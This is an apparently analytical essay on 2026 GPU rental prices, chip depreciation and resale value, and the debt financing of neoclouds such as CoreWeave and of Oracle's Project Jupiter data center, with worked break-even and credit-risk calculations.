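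GPU rents don't have to fall when AI services get cheaper. The value of a GPU hour to a developer depends on both how much work the chip does in that hour and the price of that work. Suppose a GPU answers 1,000 questions an hour at 1 cent each, so the hour brings in $10. Better software then lets it answer 5,000, and the price drops to 0.4 cents. The hour now brings in $20, even though each answer is 60 percent cheaper. If the price drops to 0.1 cents instead, the hour brings in only $5.

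So the cause of a price cut matters to anyone who owns chips:

- Better software can raise the output of existing GPUs, and so may raise their rents.
- Faster chips do nothing for the output of the old ones, which have to compete with them.
- A price war lowers the price of the work without raising anyone's output.

Gundlach and colleagues think software, hardware and market forces have all contributed to falling prices. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* suggests that efficiency contributed a lot. Capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity supported about 1.8 times as much work.

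Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, argues that AI companies already charge less than their services cost and that the gap is widening. Rising GPU rents and falling token prices don't prove this by themselves, because the number of tokens from each GPU-hour also changes. But in autumn 2026, a developer that paid 48 percent more for a GPU-hour and charged 49 percent less for a token needed 2.9 times as many tokens from each hour (1.48 / 0.51) to keep compute at the same share of its revenue. Software is unlikely to have improved that much in three months if it took a year to improve 1.8 times. Developers that rented at market prices therefore probably spent a larger share of their revenue on compute, while older long-term contracts protected others for the time being.

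### What a GPU rents for

GPU rents fell for about two years and then rose. An index of H100 rents from the research firm SemiAnalysis fell by about 57 percent between the second half of 2023 and October 2025 (Feeley, 2026, *Are the Neoclouds Done?*). Rents rose during 2026, and in September Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, SemiAnalysis's review of companies that rent out GPUs, that "GPU supply has gone to zero". By late October, rents had risen by about 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the B200 and 160 percent for the H200. The H100 was still well below its 2023 price, because undoing a 57 percent fall takes a 133 percent rise.

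Sources disagree widely about current rents. The October figures below come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the November 28 figures come from its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The December figures come from the index makers Ornn and SemiAnalysis, as reported in Sizov's *The AI bubble is holding firm* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story.

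| Chip | Date in 2026 | Kind of figure | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | October 16 | Completed neocloud rentals | $2.74 |
| H100 | October 12–18 | Median advertised price | $3.53 |
| H100 | November 28 | Implied rental price | $2.95 |
| H200 | November 28 | Implied rental price | $6.88 |
| B200 | November 28 | Implied rental price | $9.52 |
| B200 | Early December | Ornn index | $8.92 |
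| B200 | Early December | SemiAnalysis index | $6.62 |
| B300 | November 28 | Implied rental price | $10.85 |

An advertised price is what a provider asks from a customer who makes no commitment. The October median covered 36 listings from 34 providers, whether or not anyone accepted the offers. The index of completed rentals gives more weight to large deals. Large customers can usually bargain. Until late November, SpaceX charged $15 to $15.50 an hour for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the family that includes the B200), while customers such as Anthropic and Google paid about $10 to $12. The kind of provider also matters. Silicon Data, whose *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* tracks token prices, covers neoclouds and hyperscalers separately in its H100 rental data.

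Spot prices, which are for immediate use, also move more than contract prices. Silicon Data's figures, reported in TMTPost's *Nvidia B200 spot rents in November up 28% on six months earlier*, show that between May and November 2026 the B200's spot rent rose by 28 percent, its 12-month contract price by 22 percent and its 24-month price by 14 percent. This makes sense if customers and providers expect the shortage to ease, because a customer that needs a chip this week may pay a very high price for it but won't agree to pay that price for two years.

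Longer contracts give a rough forecast of rents several years ahead. In Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, the price of a B200 for three years is 69.1 percent of the one-month price, and for five years it is 53.8 percent. The five-year customer pays less per hour because the last two years are cheap. The rent implied for those two years is

(5 × 53.8 − 3 × 69.1) / 2 ≈ 31 percent

of the one-month price. If the B200 rents for $6 an hour today, the market is treating it as a chip that will rent for less than $2 in its fourth and fifth years. The same calculation gives 47 percent for the H100 and 74 percent for the older A100, whose rent has less far to fall. Ornn's analysts estimate these prices, and nobody has to trade at them, so they are weaker evidence than signed contracts would be.

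### Does demand make up for lower prices?

After a price cut of 49 percent, like the fall in Anthropic's token prices, a company has to sell 96 percent more to keep its revenue the same.

Economists measure how demand responds to price by its elasticity, roughly the percentage rise in quantity for each 1 percent fall in price. If the elasticity stays at e, a price cut to a fraction f of the old price multiplies the quantity by f^(−e) and revenue by f^(1 − e). Small differences in e add up when prices fall this fast:

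| Elasticity | Revenue after the price halves | Revenue after a 13-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13 percent lower | 40 percent lower |
| 1.0 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 15 percent higher | 67 percent higher |

Optimists about AI spending cite the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century argument that using coal more efficiently would lead people to burn more of it. Phillips accepts that cheaper tokens have led people to use more of them, but points out that investors need customers to spend more dollars. By his account, usage surged in 2026 while spending slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, which tracks business spending, told him that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest because a fairly cheap model can now do much of their work.

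Falling prices are a warning about growth, but they don't show that total spending has fallen. Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 was about nine times the revenue it lost to price cuts. EconoTimes reported in November that paid use of AI models had risen 79 percent as average prices fell. That increase offsets any price cut of less than 44 percent.

These numbers don't give a reliable price elasticity, because developers released better models while they were cutting prices, and customers might have bought more even if prices had stayed the same. The market for the A100, an older chip, shows that demand can grow for reasons other than lower prices. Between March and September 2026, the A100's spot rent rose by 20 percent, the number of A100s that tracked providers listed rose by 13 percent, and the share of those that customers were renting rose from 74 to 90 percent.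 Customers were therefore renting about 37 percent more A100s at a higher price. Whatever raised demand could disappear without any change in price.

Efficiency gains can also limit demand for rented GPUs. If each GPU-hour produces 1.8 times as many tokens as a year ago, customers have to use 80 percent more tokens before developers need any more GPU-hours. If token use grows more slowly than that, developers can sell more tokens every year and still rent fewer chips.

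### How long is a GPU worth running?

A company that buys a GPU spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, which is called depreciation. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its servers over six years, and Nebius, another neocloud, moved from four years to five in January 2026. The choice has a large effect on reported profit. Suppose a company buys $6 billion of chips and earns $1.8 billion a year from them after running costs. If it assumes the chips will last six years, it deducts $1 billion a year and reports a profit of $800 million. If it assumes three years, it deducts $2 billion a year and reports a loss of $200 million, even though it has the same amount of cash.

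The investor Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming longer lives for their chips, even though Nvidia brings out better ones every two or three years. The investor and writer Paul Kedrosky, quoted in *Mind The GAAP* (2025), thought that chips used for training might wear out in two years, or even 18 months, because they run hot around the clock. *Mind The GAAP* calculated that if hardware is about 60 percent of the price of a data center and lasts two years, the owner has to spend 30 percent of the original price on replacements every year.

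Kedrosky's estimate of how long AI chips last looks too low. Customers were renting 90 percent of the A100s on offer in September 2026, more than six years after Nvidia announced the chip. Rent for the H100 was rising in November 2026, well over three years after it went on sale. But these figures cover only working chips, so they don't show how many have failed. Many A100s are also much newer than the design, because Nvidia kept selling them for years.

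Burry's argument about obsolescence is harder to dismiss. In the two years or so to October 2025, the H100's rent fell by 57 percent, while a company using a six-year life would have written off only a third of the chip's cost. If rents keep falling at that pace, about 34 percent a year, an owner who runs a chip for six years earns about 60 percent of the total rent in the first two. Six years could then be the right lifetime, but equal yearly deductions would be much too small at the start. Rents rose in 2026, which helped owners who still had H100s to rent out, but a six-year schedule is not cautious if it depends on a shortage of chips.

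Ornn, which sells GPU price data, thinks old chips will keep earning money for years because they can run open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on hardware they choose. Ornn compared the cost of producing a million tokens on different chips, assuming September 2026 rents and full use. With an open-weight model that uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, the cost was $0.12 on an A100, $0.27 on an H100 and $0.15 on a B200. With a model that uses all its parameters for each token, the cost was $0.28 on an A100 and $0.16 on a B200. The A100 and H100 results come from different test setups, and one A100 figure is an estimate.

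An A100 produces cheap tokens partly because its rent is low, and the owner of any working chip can compete by accepting a low enough rent. Owners would save money by switching off only if rent fell below running costs, which Epoch AI puts at about $0.9 billion a year for a one-gigawatt data center that costs $38 billion to build. Rents could therefore fall to roughly a ninth of full yearly cost before that happened.

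The calculation changes if a site has no spare power. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts and the B200 at about 1,000. At late-November rents, an H100 earned about $4.20 per kilowatt-hour at maximum rated power, and a B200 about $9.50. An owner who can get B200s but not more electricity may therefore replace H100s that are still profitable. Those H100s can move to a site with spare power, where they may still be worth running.

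### What a used GPU would sell for

A GPU's resale price depends on the total rent a buyer expects to collect. Suppose a GPU earns $1 an hour after running costs, or about $8,800 a year if it is always rented. With four years of use left, it is worth at most about $35,000. A year later it is worth at most about $26,000, even if its rent has not changed. News of a faster chip could lower the resale price at once, long before it lowers the rent. EconoTimes warns that H100 rental figures do not measure second-hand prices.

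Feeley used rents as a stand-in for resale values anyway. In a hypothetical example, a neocloud borrows $700 million to buy $1 billion of GPUs. If their resale value falls by 57 percent, as H100 rents did, the chips are worth $430 million two years later. The example illustrates the risk, but it isn't an estimate of lenders' losses in 2026. It leaves out two years of repayments, and its rental data stop in October 2025, before rents rose. A lender who relied on the high spot rents of late 2026 would overvalue the chips. In Ornn's figures, the rate for renting an H200 for three years is only 51 percent of the one-month rate, and the three-year rate is a better guide to what a buyer would pay for the chip.

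### From shortage to glut

By late November 2026 the shortage had begun to ease. SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters of Blackwell chips by 20 to 35 percent. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour per chip, 23 percent below the market rate. Ornn's index of B300 rental prices had fallen by 24 percent since mid-October. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply".

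The index makers were calmer. Ornn told TechCrunch it had seen a one-time dip after new American rules stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely, and Silicon Data saw no effect on demand. The head of General Compute, a neocloud, estimated that the rules might free about one gigawatt of computing, which he thought was too little to cause an extraordinary glut. Even after the dip, the B200's rent was 40 percent higher than three months earlier on Ornn's index and 20 percent higher on SemiAnalysis's.

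New supply in 2027 threatens rents much more than the chips freed by the rules do. In June 2026, JPMorgan estimated that manufacturers shipped 10.1 million AI chips in 2025 and would ship 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. The 2027 shipments would equal 88 percent of the combined total for 2025 and 2026. If the chips shipped in those two years were the whole stock, and demand at current rents grew by only 50 percent during 2027, rents would have to fall by about 20 percent for every chip to be rented, assuming an elasticity of 1 (1.5 / 1.88 = 0.80). Including chips from before 2025 would make the fall smaller, and accounting for the greater speed of new chips would make it larger. Demand could also grow much faster. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although higher rents account for some of the recent growth.

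A shortage can also hide spare capacity. Companies that fear they won't get chips later rent more than they need, which makes demand look stronger than it is. When rents begin to fall, these companies have less reason to keep the extra chips, and supply rises as demand weakens. This may have already started. According to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers see signs that some AI startups committed to more servers than they can use. SpaceX's leases could speed up the rise in supply, because either side can end them with 90 days' notice.

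Servers can go unsold because data centers lack room for them, even when there isn't too much compute. CFi.CN's *AI's core indicator is not yet flashing red* (2026) mentions a worry that chip makers will deliver more chips than data centers can hold. Chips would then pile up in warehouses and their sale price would fall, while rents for installed chips stayed high. A surplus of installed GPUs would push rents down directly and would be much worse for owners.

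Rents would probably have to fall a long way to stop new building. CFi.CN reports that at current rents a cloud provider earns back the cost of a B200 in about nine months, or 0.75 of a year's rent. Applying Epoch AI's capital recovery factor of 0.24 gives an annual cost of 0.18 of a year's rent. Servers are about 60 percent of a data center's full cost, so the full annual cost is about 0.30 of a year's rent. On these assumptions, rents could fall by some 70 percent before a new data center failed to cover its cost. The true margin is smaller because many chips earn lower contract rents, some sit idle, and the cost of a chip excludes the rest of its server. Companies also kept building while the H100's rent fell by 57 percent. A fall that size could still ruin an owner who had borrowed on the assumption that the rents of late 2026 would last.

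## CoreWeave and the credit squeeze of autumn 2026

In June 2026, CoreWeave sold bonds that yielded 9.675 percent a year. By mid-October, investors wanted about 15 percent to hold them, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). On November 6, *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) put the yield on the company's 2032 bond above 16 percent. Yet GPU rents had mostly risen since June, and CoreWeave had raised its prices twice. CoreWeave was losing its lenders' confidence while its income grew, unlike the Bitcoin miners that lost theirs in 2022 because their income collapsed.

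### Loans against chips, bonds without collateral

In a typical CoreWeave deal, a customer promises to pay for a cluster of chips for several years, whether or not it uses them. A CoreWeave subsidiary then borrows to buy the chips, drawing the loan in pieces as equipment arrives. The customer's payments cover running costs, then interest and principal, and the parent company gets what is left. If the subsidiary defaults, its lenders can seize the chips and almost everything else it owns. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Nitin Agrawal said that payments under a typical five-year contract repay the whole loan, so the chips are free of debt when the contract ends.

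Buyers of the parent company's bonds have no claim on the chips. They depend on what the subsidiaries can pass up after paying their own lenders, so a fall in rents hurts them first. In its quarterly report for March 2026, CoreWeave (2026) listed $25.15 billion of debt:

| Kind of debt | Amount | Effective interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loans against chips and customer contracts | $11.82 billion | 7 to 15 percent |
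| Credit from equipment makers and a software vendor | $5.04 billion | 10 percent |
| Senior notes of the parent company | $3.75 billion | 10 percent |
| Convertible notes, which holders can exchange for shares | $2.76 billion | 2 to 7 percent |
| Revolving bank credit | $1.50 billion | 6 percent |
| Loan from the investment firm Magnetar | $0.28 billion | 12 percent |

The 15 percent in the first row is the rate on CoreWeave's oldest chip-backed loan. The 7 percent is the rate on an $8.5 billion loan from March 2026, the first of its kind to get an investment-grade rating, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026). That loan's strong protections require the subsidiary to keep enough cash for the next three months of payments and running costs, and to hedge nearly all of its exposure to floating interest rates.

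CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan in August was riskier than its March loan. It lasts about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average three, so lenders are betting that somebody will rent the chips in years four and five. CoreWeave (2026) presented this as a sign of confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's GPUs, but lenders charged more for the risk. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that bankers first offered the loan at 4.25 to 4.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate, and that CoreWeave ended up paying 5.5 points above it. The March loan's floating rate was only 2.25 points above the benchmark.

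CoreWeave's guarantee of the August loan also weakens the separation between subsidiaries and parent. If the chips sell for too little to repay the loan, those lenders can pursue the parent for the rest. By the end of September, such claims covered $41.6 billion of the company's $46.9 billion of debt, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*. Bondholders could therefore have to share the parent's remaining assets with lenders who had already taken the chips.

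### Income and payments due

CoreWeave's debt grew from $25.1 billion in March to $35.6 billion at the end of June and $46.9 billion at the end of September. The company had to repay 47 percent of the March total by the end of 2027. Fast repayment protects lenders against chips going out of date, but it takes a lot of cash.

In the second quarter, CoreWeave earned $1.51 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and share-based pay. Interest took $640 million, which left $870 million. Principal on the debts it had in March was falling due at about $2 billion a quarter. In Minsky's terms, CoreWeave was a speculative borrower, one that can pay its interest but has to refinance its principal. These figures make it look a little weaker than it was, because it was growing fast and had already paid for $11.9 billion of equipment and construction that was not yet in service. Revenue then rose by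 42 percent in a single quarter, to $3.66 billion, while interest rose by 32 percent.

Customers now fill part of the gap. They paid CoreWeave $2.1 billion in advance during the third quarter, more than its operating cash flow of just under $2.0 billion. The company spent $9.4 billion in cash on equipment that quarter. Dina (2026) reports in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* that it expects about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits by early 2027. CoreWeave pays no interest on this money but must provide computing in return in later quarters, when it will record the revenue without receiving new cash.

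It also makes CoreWeave depend even more on a few customers. The company's annual report for 2025 warns about how much of its revenue comes from a small group, and *Primary documents*, a collection of its disclosures, calls this "the central exposure". Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the main customers. If such companies cut spending, a neocloud could get fewer or shorter contracts and wait longer for prepayments, so its revenue and one of its main sources of finance could weaken at the same time.

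As of March, CoreWeave had signed building leases worth $40.7 billion that had not yet started, plus a 16-year lease on one large site for about $19 billion more. Parekh reports that some investors compare CoreWeave with WeWork, which rented offices on long leases and sublet them for short periods. CoreWeave rejects the comparison. It is fair in that CoreWeave's leases also outlast its customer contracts, but those contracts run for years, while WeWork's customers often paid by the month.

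### The squeeze

Credit had been easier to get in June, when Applied Digital, a data-center landlord, sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds (rated below investment grade) at 7 percent interest to build a site for CoreWeave. Six months earlier, investors had required 10 percent to finance the same project, according to Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*.

Part of the reversal had little to do with AI. Ma (2026), in *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*, reports that war with Iran and high oil prices pushed bond yields to their highest levels in more than 20 years, and that the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates again. But CoreWeave's yield rose by more than five percentage points between June and mid-October, far more than general interest rates could explain. Investors also doubted that AI spending would pay off, and some banks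 thought they already had too many of these loans. Mills (2026), in *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking*, cites a Financial Times count showing that AI-related debt issuance worldwide fell 80 percent, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September.

Junk-rated builders had the most trouble. In late October, Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) described the junk-bond market as on hold until after the American midterm elections. Nebius instead took a $3.5 billion loan from Citi, which it must repay within 364 days at an interest margin that rises every 90 days. Such a bridge loan is reasonable if the bond market reopens soon, but if it doesn't, Nebius will have to repay the debt next autumn while still needing long-term funding.

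Safer borrowers could still raise large sums. Goldman Sachs counted five AI bond deals worth $67 billion between October 29 and early November, nearly three times the total for September. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of debt, but a few giant deals can swing the monthly figures, so the 80 percent fall doesn't establish a trend on its own. The gap between borrowers is better evidence. In early November, insuring $100 of Nvidia's debt against default for a year cost about $1.39, while insuring the same amount of CoreWeave's debt cost about $11.

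The price of insurance gives a rough idea of what investors feared. If creditors would recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, a common assumption, an $11 premium corresponds to a yearly chance of default of

0.11 / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 18 percent

Over five years that adds up to about 64 percent, close to the "better than 60%" that the New York Times reported in October. But if creditors would recover only 20 cents on the dollar, about what telecom bondholders got after 2001, the same premium implies 52 percent. Sellers of insurance also charge extra for taking on risk, so the real odds were probably lower than either number.

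At a yield of 16 percent, a buyer in November could get CoreWeave's 2032 bond for about 77 cents on the dollar, by a standard bond calculation. That yield does not raise CoreWeave's payments on bonds it has already sold, but it would raise the cost of new borrowing. Agrawal said in November that at such yields the company did not plan to sell more unsecured parent-company debt through 2027. CoreWeave was instead preparing another loan backed by customer contracts, which it expected to get an investment-grade rating and a yield of 7 to 7.5 percent.

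### How CoreWeave and Nvidia replied

Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said markets can "misunderstand and act irrationally" and told employees the company's signed contracts were more than enough to support its debts. Those contracts were worth $132.5 billion at the end of September, nearly three times the debt. But this is future revenue, and CoreWeave has to pay for electricity, staff and buildings out of it before lenders get anything. It also has to buy many of the chips before it can earn the revenue. At the end of June, a little more than half of the contracted revenue came from contracts it had begun delivering on.

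Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that CoreWeave needed no financial backstop and that its cost of capital was falling. He was right about the average cost of its debt. Agrawal had said in August that it had dropped by almost three percentage points in a year, and it was 7.9 percent in the third quarter. But the average rises slowly when new borrowing gets more expensive, because old loans keep their old terms, and the cost of new unsecured borrowing had risen by more than half.

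Huang is also an interested party, since Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and sells it chips. Nvidia already gives CoreWeave some protection through a $6.3 billion agreement to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. The agreement runs until 2032, but the total is less than two quarters of CoreWeave's current revenue. It could help with a temporary gap between tenants, but not with a long fall in rents. Nvidia's backing also doesn't guarantee that investors will invest. Firmus, another neocloud Nvidia supports, shelved a share sale in October that would have valued it at more than $30 billion.

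CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40 percent of their value that month, then rose by more than 7 percent in late trading after the November results, according to trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026).

In the gloomiest forecast of the month, the research firm Gartner said it expects more than 80 percent of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030. It also expects AI providers to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn no more than $3.6 trillion in related revenue by then. That comparison overstates the problem, because chips bought in 2029 and 2030 will generate most of their revenue after 2030. The forecast about neoclouds is plausible, since many are small and large companies can raise money more easily. But neoclouds that lose their independence are usually bought, and the buyers would probably keep the machines running.

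### A cluster of 1,000 GPUs

To compare the damage from higher interest rates with the damage from lower rents, suppose a neocloud buys 1,000 GPUs at $50,000 each, including each chip's share of the server and network. It puts in $10 million and borrows $40 million, which it repays in five equal yearly payments. Customers rent the chips 80 percent of the time, or about 7.01 million GPU-hours a year, and running each GPU costs $0.60 per rented hour.

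The break-even rent is the running cost plus the yearly loan payment divided by the hours rented:

- At 9 percent interest, the payment is $10.28 million, and break-even is 0.60 + 10.28 / 7.01 ≈ $2.07 an hour.
- At 15 percent, the payment is $11.93 million, and break-even is 0.60 + 11.93 / 7.01 ≈ $2.30.

Six extra percentage points of interest raise the break-even rent by only 11 percent, because most of each payment is principal. Losing customers raises it more. If customers rent the chips 60 percent of the time instead of 80, the break-even rent at 9 percent interest rises to $2.56 an hour. None of these figures includes any payment to the owner, who would need another $0.29 an hour just to recover the $10 million over five years.

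A credit squeeze can still greatly slow building if lenders offer smaller loans. If they will finance only 60 percent of the cluster, the owner has to put in $20 million instead of $10 million, so each dollar of its own money buys half as many GPUs.

If the chips rent for $3 an hour, the cluster earns $16.8 million a year after running costs, which is $6.5 million more than the debt payments at 9 percent interest. If the rent halves to $1.50, it earns $6.3 million, which is $4.0 million less than the payments. That covers the first year's interest of $3.6 million but not all the principal due. At 15 percent, the first year's interest is $6.0 million, so the lower rent leaves almost nothing for principal.

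Trouble with lenders can start well before that. CoreWeave's August loan requires the borrower's cash to be at least 1.35 times its payments, starting by the end of 2026. Under the same rule, a loan on this cluster would breach its terms at a rent of $2.58 if the interest rate were 9 percent, and at $2.90 if it were 15 percent. At the 15 percent rate, a 4 percent fall in rent from $3 would cause a breach.

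Long contracts delay all of this. The table assumes that the interest rate is 9 percent and that the market rent falls to $1.50 right after the cluster opens. The customer pays $3 until its contract ends, after which the chips rent at the market price.

| Length of the contract | Spare cash during the contract | Debt left when it ends | Total shortfall afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | None | $40.0 million | $19.9 million |
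| One year | $6.5 million | $33.3 million | $15.9 million |
| Three years | $19.6 million | $18.1 million | $8.0 million |
| Five years | $32.7 million | None | None |

Under a five-year contract, the lender loses nothing when rents halve, as long as the customer can and does keep paying. A customer that could rent the same chips elsewhere at half the price will at least try to renegotiate. The three-year row resembles the August loan. The owner's spare cash would more than cover the later shortfall if the owner had kept it, but a fast-growing neocloud will probably have spent it on the next cluster. When the contract ends, the lender is owed $18.1 million on chips that will earn $12.6 million over the remaining two years of the loan.

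At $1.50 per rented hour, the chips still earn $0.90 more than they cost to run, so the lender's loss doesn't take any compute offline. But ordering another cluster at the same price would make no sense.

CoreWeave was far from this situation in late 2026. Few of its contracts were about to expire, and it had recently rented out A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, on a contract that runs into 2029. The example shows what could happen around 2029, when three-year contracts signed in 2026 end.

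### Dearer credit while rents rose

In Fisher's spiral, debtors sell assets, prices fall and the remaining debt gets harder to repay. Prices did not fall in the autumn squeeze. CoreWeave's management said that it raised prices by about 25 percent in July and another 10 percent later in the quarter, and that its older chips rented for 30 to 50 percent more than in the second quarter. The two increases compound to 37.5 percent, so a debtor renting out chips at the new prices needed to sell 27 percent fewer GPU-hours to repay a fixed sum (1 / 1.375 = 0.73). CoreWeave gained less because customers on old contracts kept paying old prices and it borrowed another $11 billion in the same quarter.

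So this was not debt deflation. It looks more like the squeeze on riskier borrowers that Bernanke described, though falling collateral values helped cause the squeeze he described. In 2026 lenders may simply have expected collateral values to fall later. That would be reasonable, given how many new chips should arrive in 2027, and it fits with the much lower rents on long contracts. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, thought the squeeze was less significant. He pointed out that investors had mainly turned against CoreWeave's unsecured debt, which he considered one of the riskiest ways to bet on AI, and that no bust had followed earlier warnings of one.

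Tight credit can even support rents on installed chips for a while, because neoclouds that can't borrow order fewer new chips to compete with them. This protection is partial, since hyperscalers can keep buying, and it doesn't help a neocloud whose bridge loan is due.

Debt deflation could still follow if rents fell while neoclouds had large short-term debts and lenders insisted on repayment. Neoclouds got through the autumn partly by using bridge loans and short customer contracts, which have made them more vulnerable to this in 2027.

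### What happened to planned building

By mid-October, the data firm RegLayer had counted at least 47 large American data-center projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked during 2026, according to Parekh. The investment firm Bernstein thought only about 35 percent of planned American capacity was credible. Lack of money was one reason, but more than 1,000 communities had also tried to restrict AI infrastructure that year, and utility regulators were refusing to connect projects that did not bring their own power. After the midterms, Goldman Sachs estimated that state moratoriums could affect 45 percent of planned capacity. CNBC linked November's rise in the cost of default insurance to this political risk.

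Moratoriums would make CoreWeave's running data centers scarcer and more valuable, but they could also leave it unable to use power it has contracted for but not yet switched on. At the end of September, it had about 1.7 gigawatts running and another 2.9 gigawatts under contract.

CoreWeave spent $14.5 billion in the third quarter, more than it had planned, partly because some deliveries came early. In November it raised the bottom of its 2026 spending forecast from $35 billion to $37 billion. But it left its year-end target for running power at a little over 1.85 gigawatts, so the higher forecast did not mean more capacity by then.

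Companies with less financial backing had larger gaps between their plans and what they had funded or built. The chief executive of Nebius said the company had raised perhaps 20 percent of the roughly $250 billion it needs for its planned 5 gigawatts. Nscale, a British neocloud, had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and plans for nearly 500,000. Anthropic can withdraw from its $45 billion deal with Nscale if a large site in West Virginia is late. These plans were always ambitious, and it is hard to tell how much of them the companies would have completed if credit had been easier to get.

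Chips arriving in late 2026 are mostly bought with money raised earlier, so the squeeze would affect new capacity only in 2027 or later. If a gigawatt costs $38 billion to build, as in Epoch AI's model, and computing equipment is at least half of that, CoreWeave would need $55 billion or more to equip its remaining 2.9 gigawatts. That exceeds all the debt it had in September. It plans to raise less than $5 billion of new debt at the parent level through 2027, so most of the money has to come from customers, new shares and further loans against chips. Its building now depends less on bond investors, who turned against it, than on whether lenders keep lending against chips and a few large customers keep paying in advance.

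## Oracle, OpenAI and data centers with one tenant

Oracle, a business-software company that now also builds data centers for OpenAI, is a much stronger borrower than CoreWeave, but its lenders grew nervous that same autumn. In September 2026, banks were quoting loans for its Project Jupiter site in New Mexico at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to a Financial Times story relayed by 金融界's *硅谷巨头被曝180亿贷款危机，AI泡沫要破了？* (2026). Healthy loans trade close to face value. The discount on about $18 billion of loans came to between $1.6 billion and $2.0 billion.

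### Who owes what in New Mexico

Project Jupiter covers about 1,400 acres near the Mexican border. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), it will have four buildings, draw 2.45 gigawatts and cost up to $165 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will have the computing power of 5.1 million H100s at the end of 2028. That is twice what 13 large American sites had when Epoch AI opened its database.

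Blue Owl, the investment firm that also put equity into Meta's Louisiana site, owns the developer. Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025) describes the loan from about 20 banks as project finance, which normally gives lenders a claim on the project's own assets. Oracle will lease the buildings, fill them with its own chips and sell the computing to OpenAI. The campus is central to a $300 billion contract between the two companies, according to 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*.

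| Who provides money or computing | What they provide | Who owes them | What they can take if they don't get paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The banks | $18 billion of loans | The project company, which relies on Oracle's payments | Normally the buildings and the right to Oracle's rent, but not Oracle's chips |
| Blue Owl | About $3 billion of equity | Nobody has to repay it, but it earns a return from Oracle's rent | Only what is left after the banks |
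| Oracle's bondholders | Loans to Oracle as a whole | Oracle | No particular asset |
| Oracle | Chips, power and computing | OpenAI | Nothing of OpenAI's, but it can rent its chips to someone else |

The banks depend directly on Oracle and only indirectly on OpenAI. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that Oracle cannot end the lease under any circumstances and is responsible for the debt costs (BNN Bloomberg, *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays*, 2026). A "hell-or-high-water" clause in the lease requires Oracle to pay rent even if the site has no power (Mark, *$ORCL’s New Mexico Data Center Lease has “Hell-or-High-Water” Terms*, 2026).

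The banks and Blue Owl have put up $21 billion in loans and equity, less than a quarter of the about $93 billion the campus would cost at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. Most of the remaining cost is for chips and other equipment, which Oracle or its customer still has to finance.

### Why the loans lost value

The campus lacked a way to get power. In January 2026, Oracle (2026) promised to pay for the site's energy and planned to generate it there with gas turbines. The company later switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. State regulators twice refused the pipeline that would supply the gas, and its planned completion slipped from August 2026 to February 2027. Oracle could truck the gas in, as it has done for more than a year at a site near Salt Lake City, but this would cost about four times as much. According to *Oracle touts Project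 Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026), the developers were still waiting for an air-quality permit in mid-October and had not started building the power plant.

In July, the rating agency S&P also cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, the lowest rating above junk. The banks had planned to sell much of the loan to other investors, but worries about Oracle's borrowing stalled the sale and left the banks holding more of it than they wanted.

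On September 24, news broke that Oracle had sent Blue Owl's unit a force majeure notice, which a company uses to warn that events beyond its control may keep it from meeting a contract. The notice extends the period in which Oracle pays a lower rent, but it doesn't let Oracle leave. The lower rent gives Blue Owl a return of 9 percent a year on its equity instead of about 11, a difference of only about $60 million a year on $3 billion. Oracle still has to cover the debt costs.

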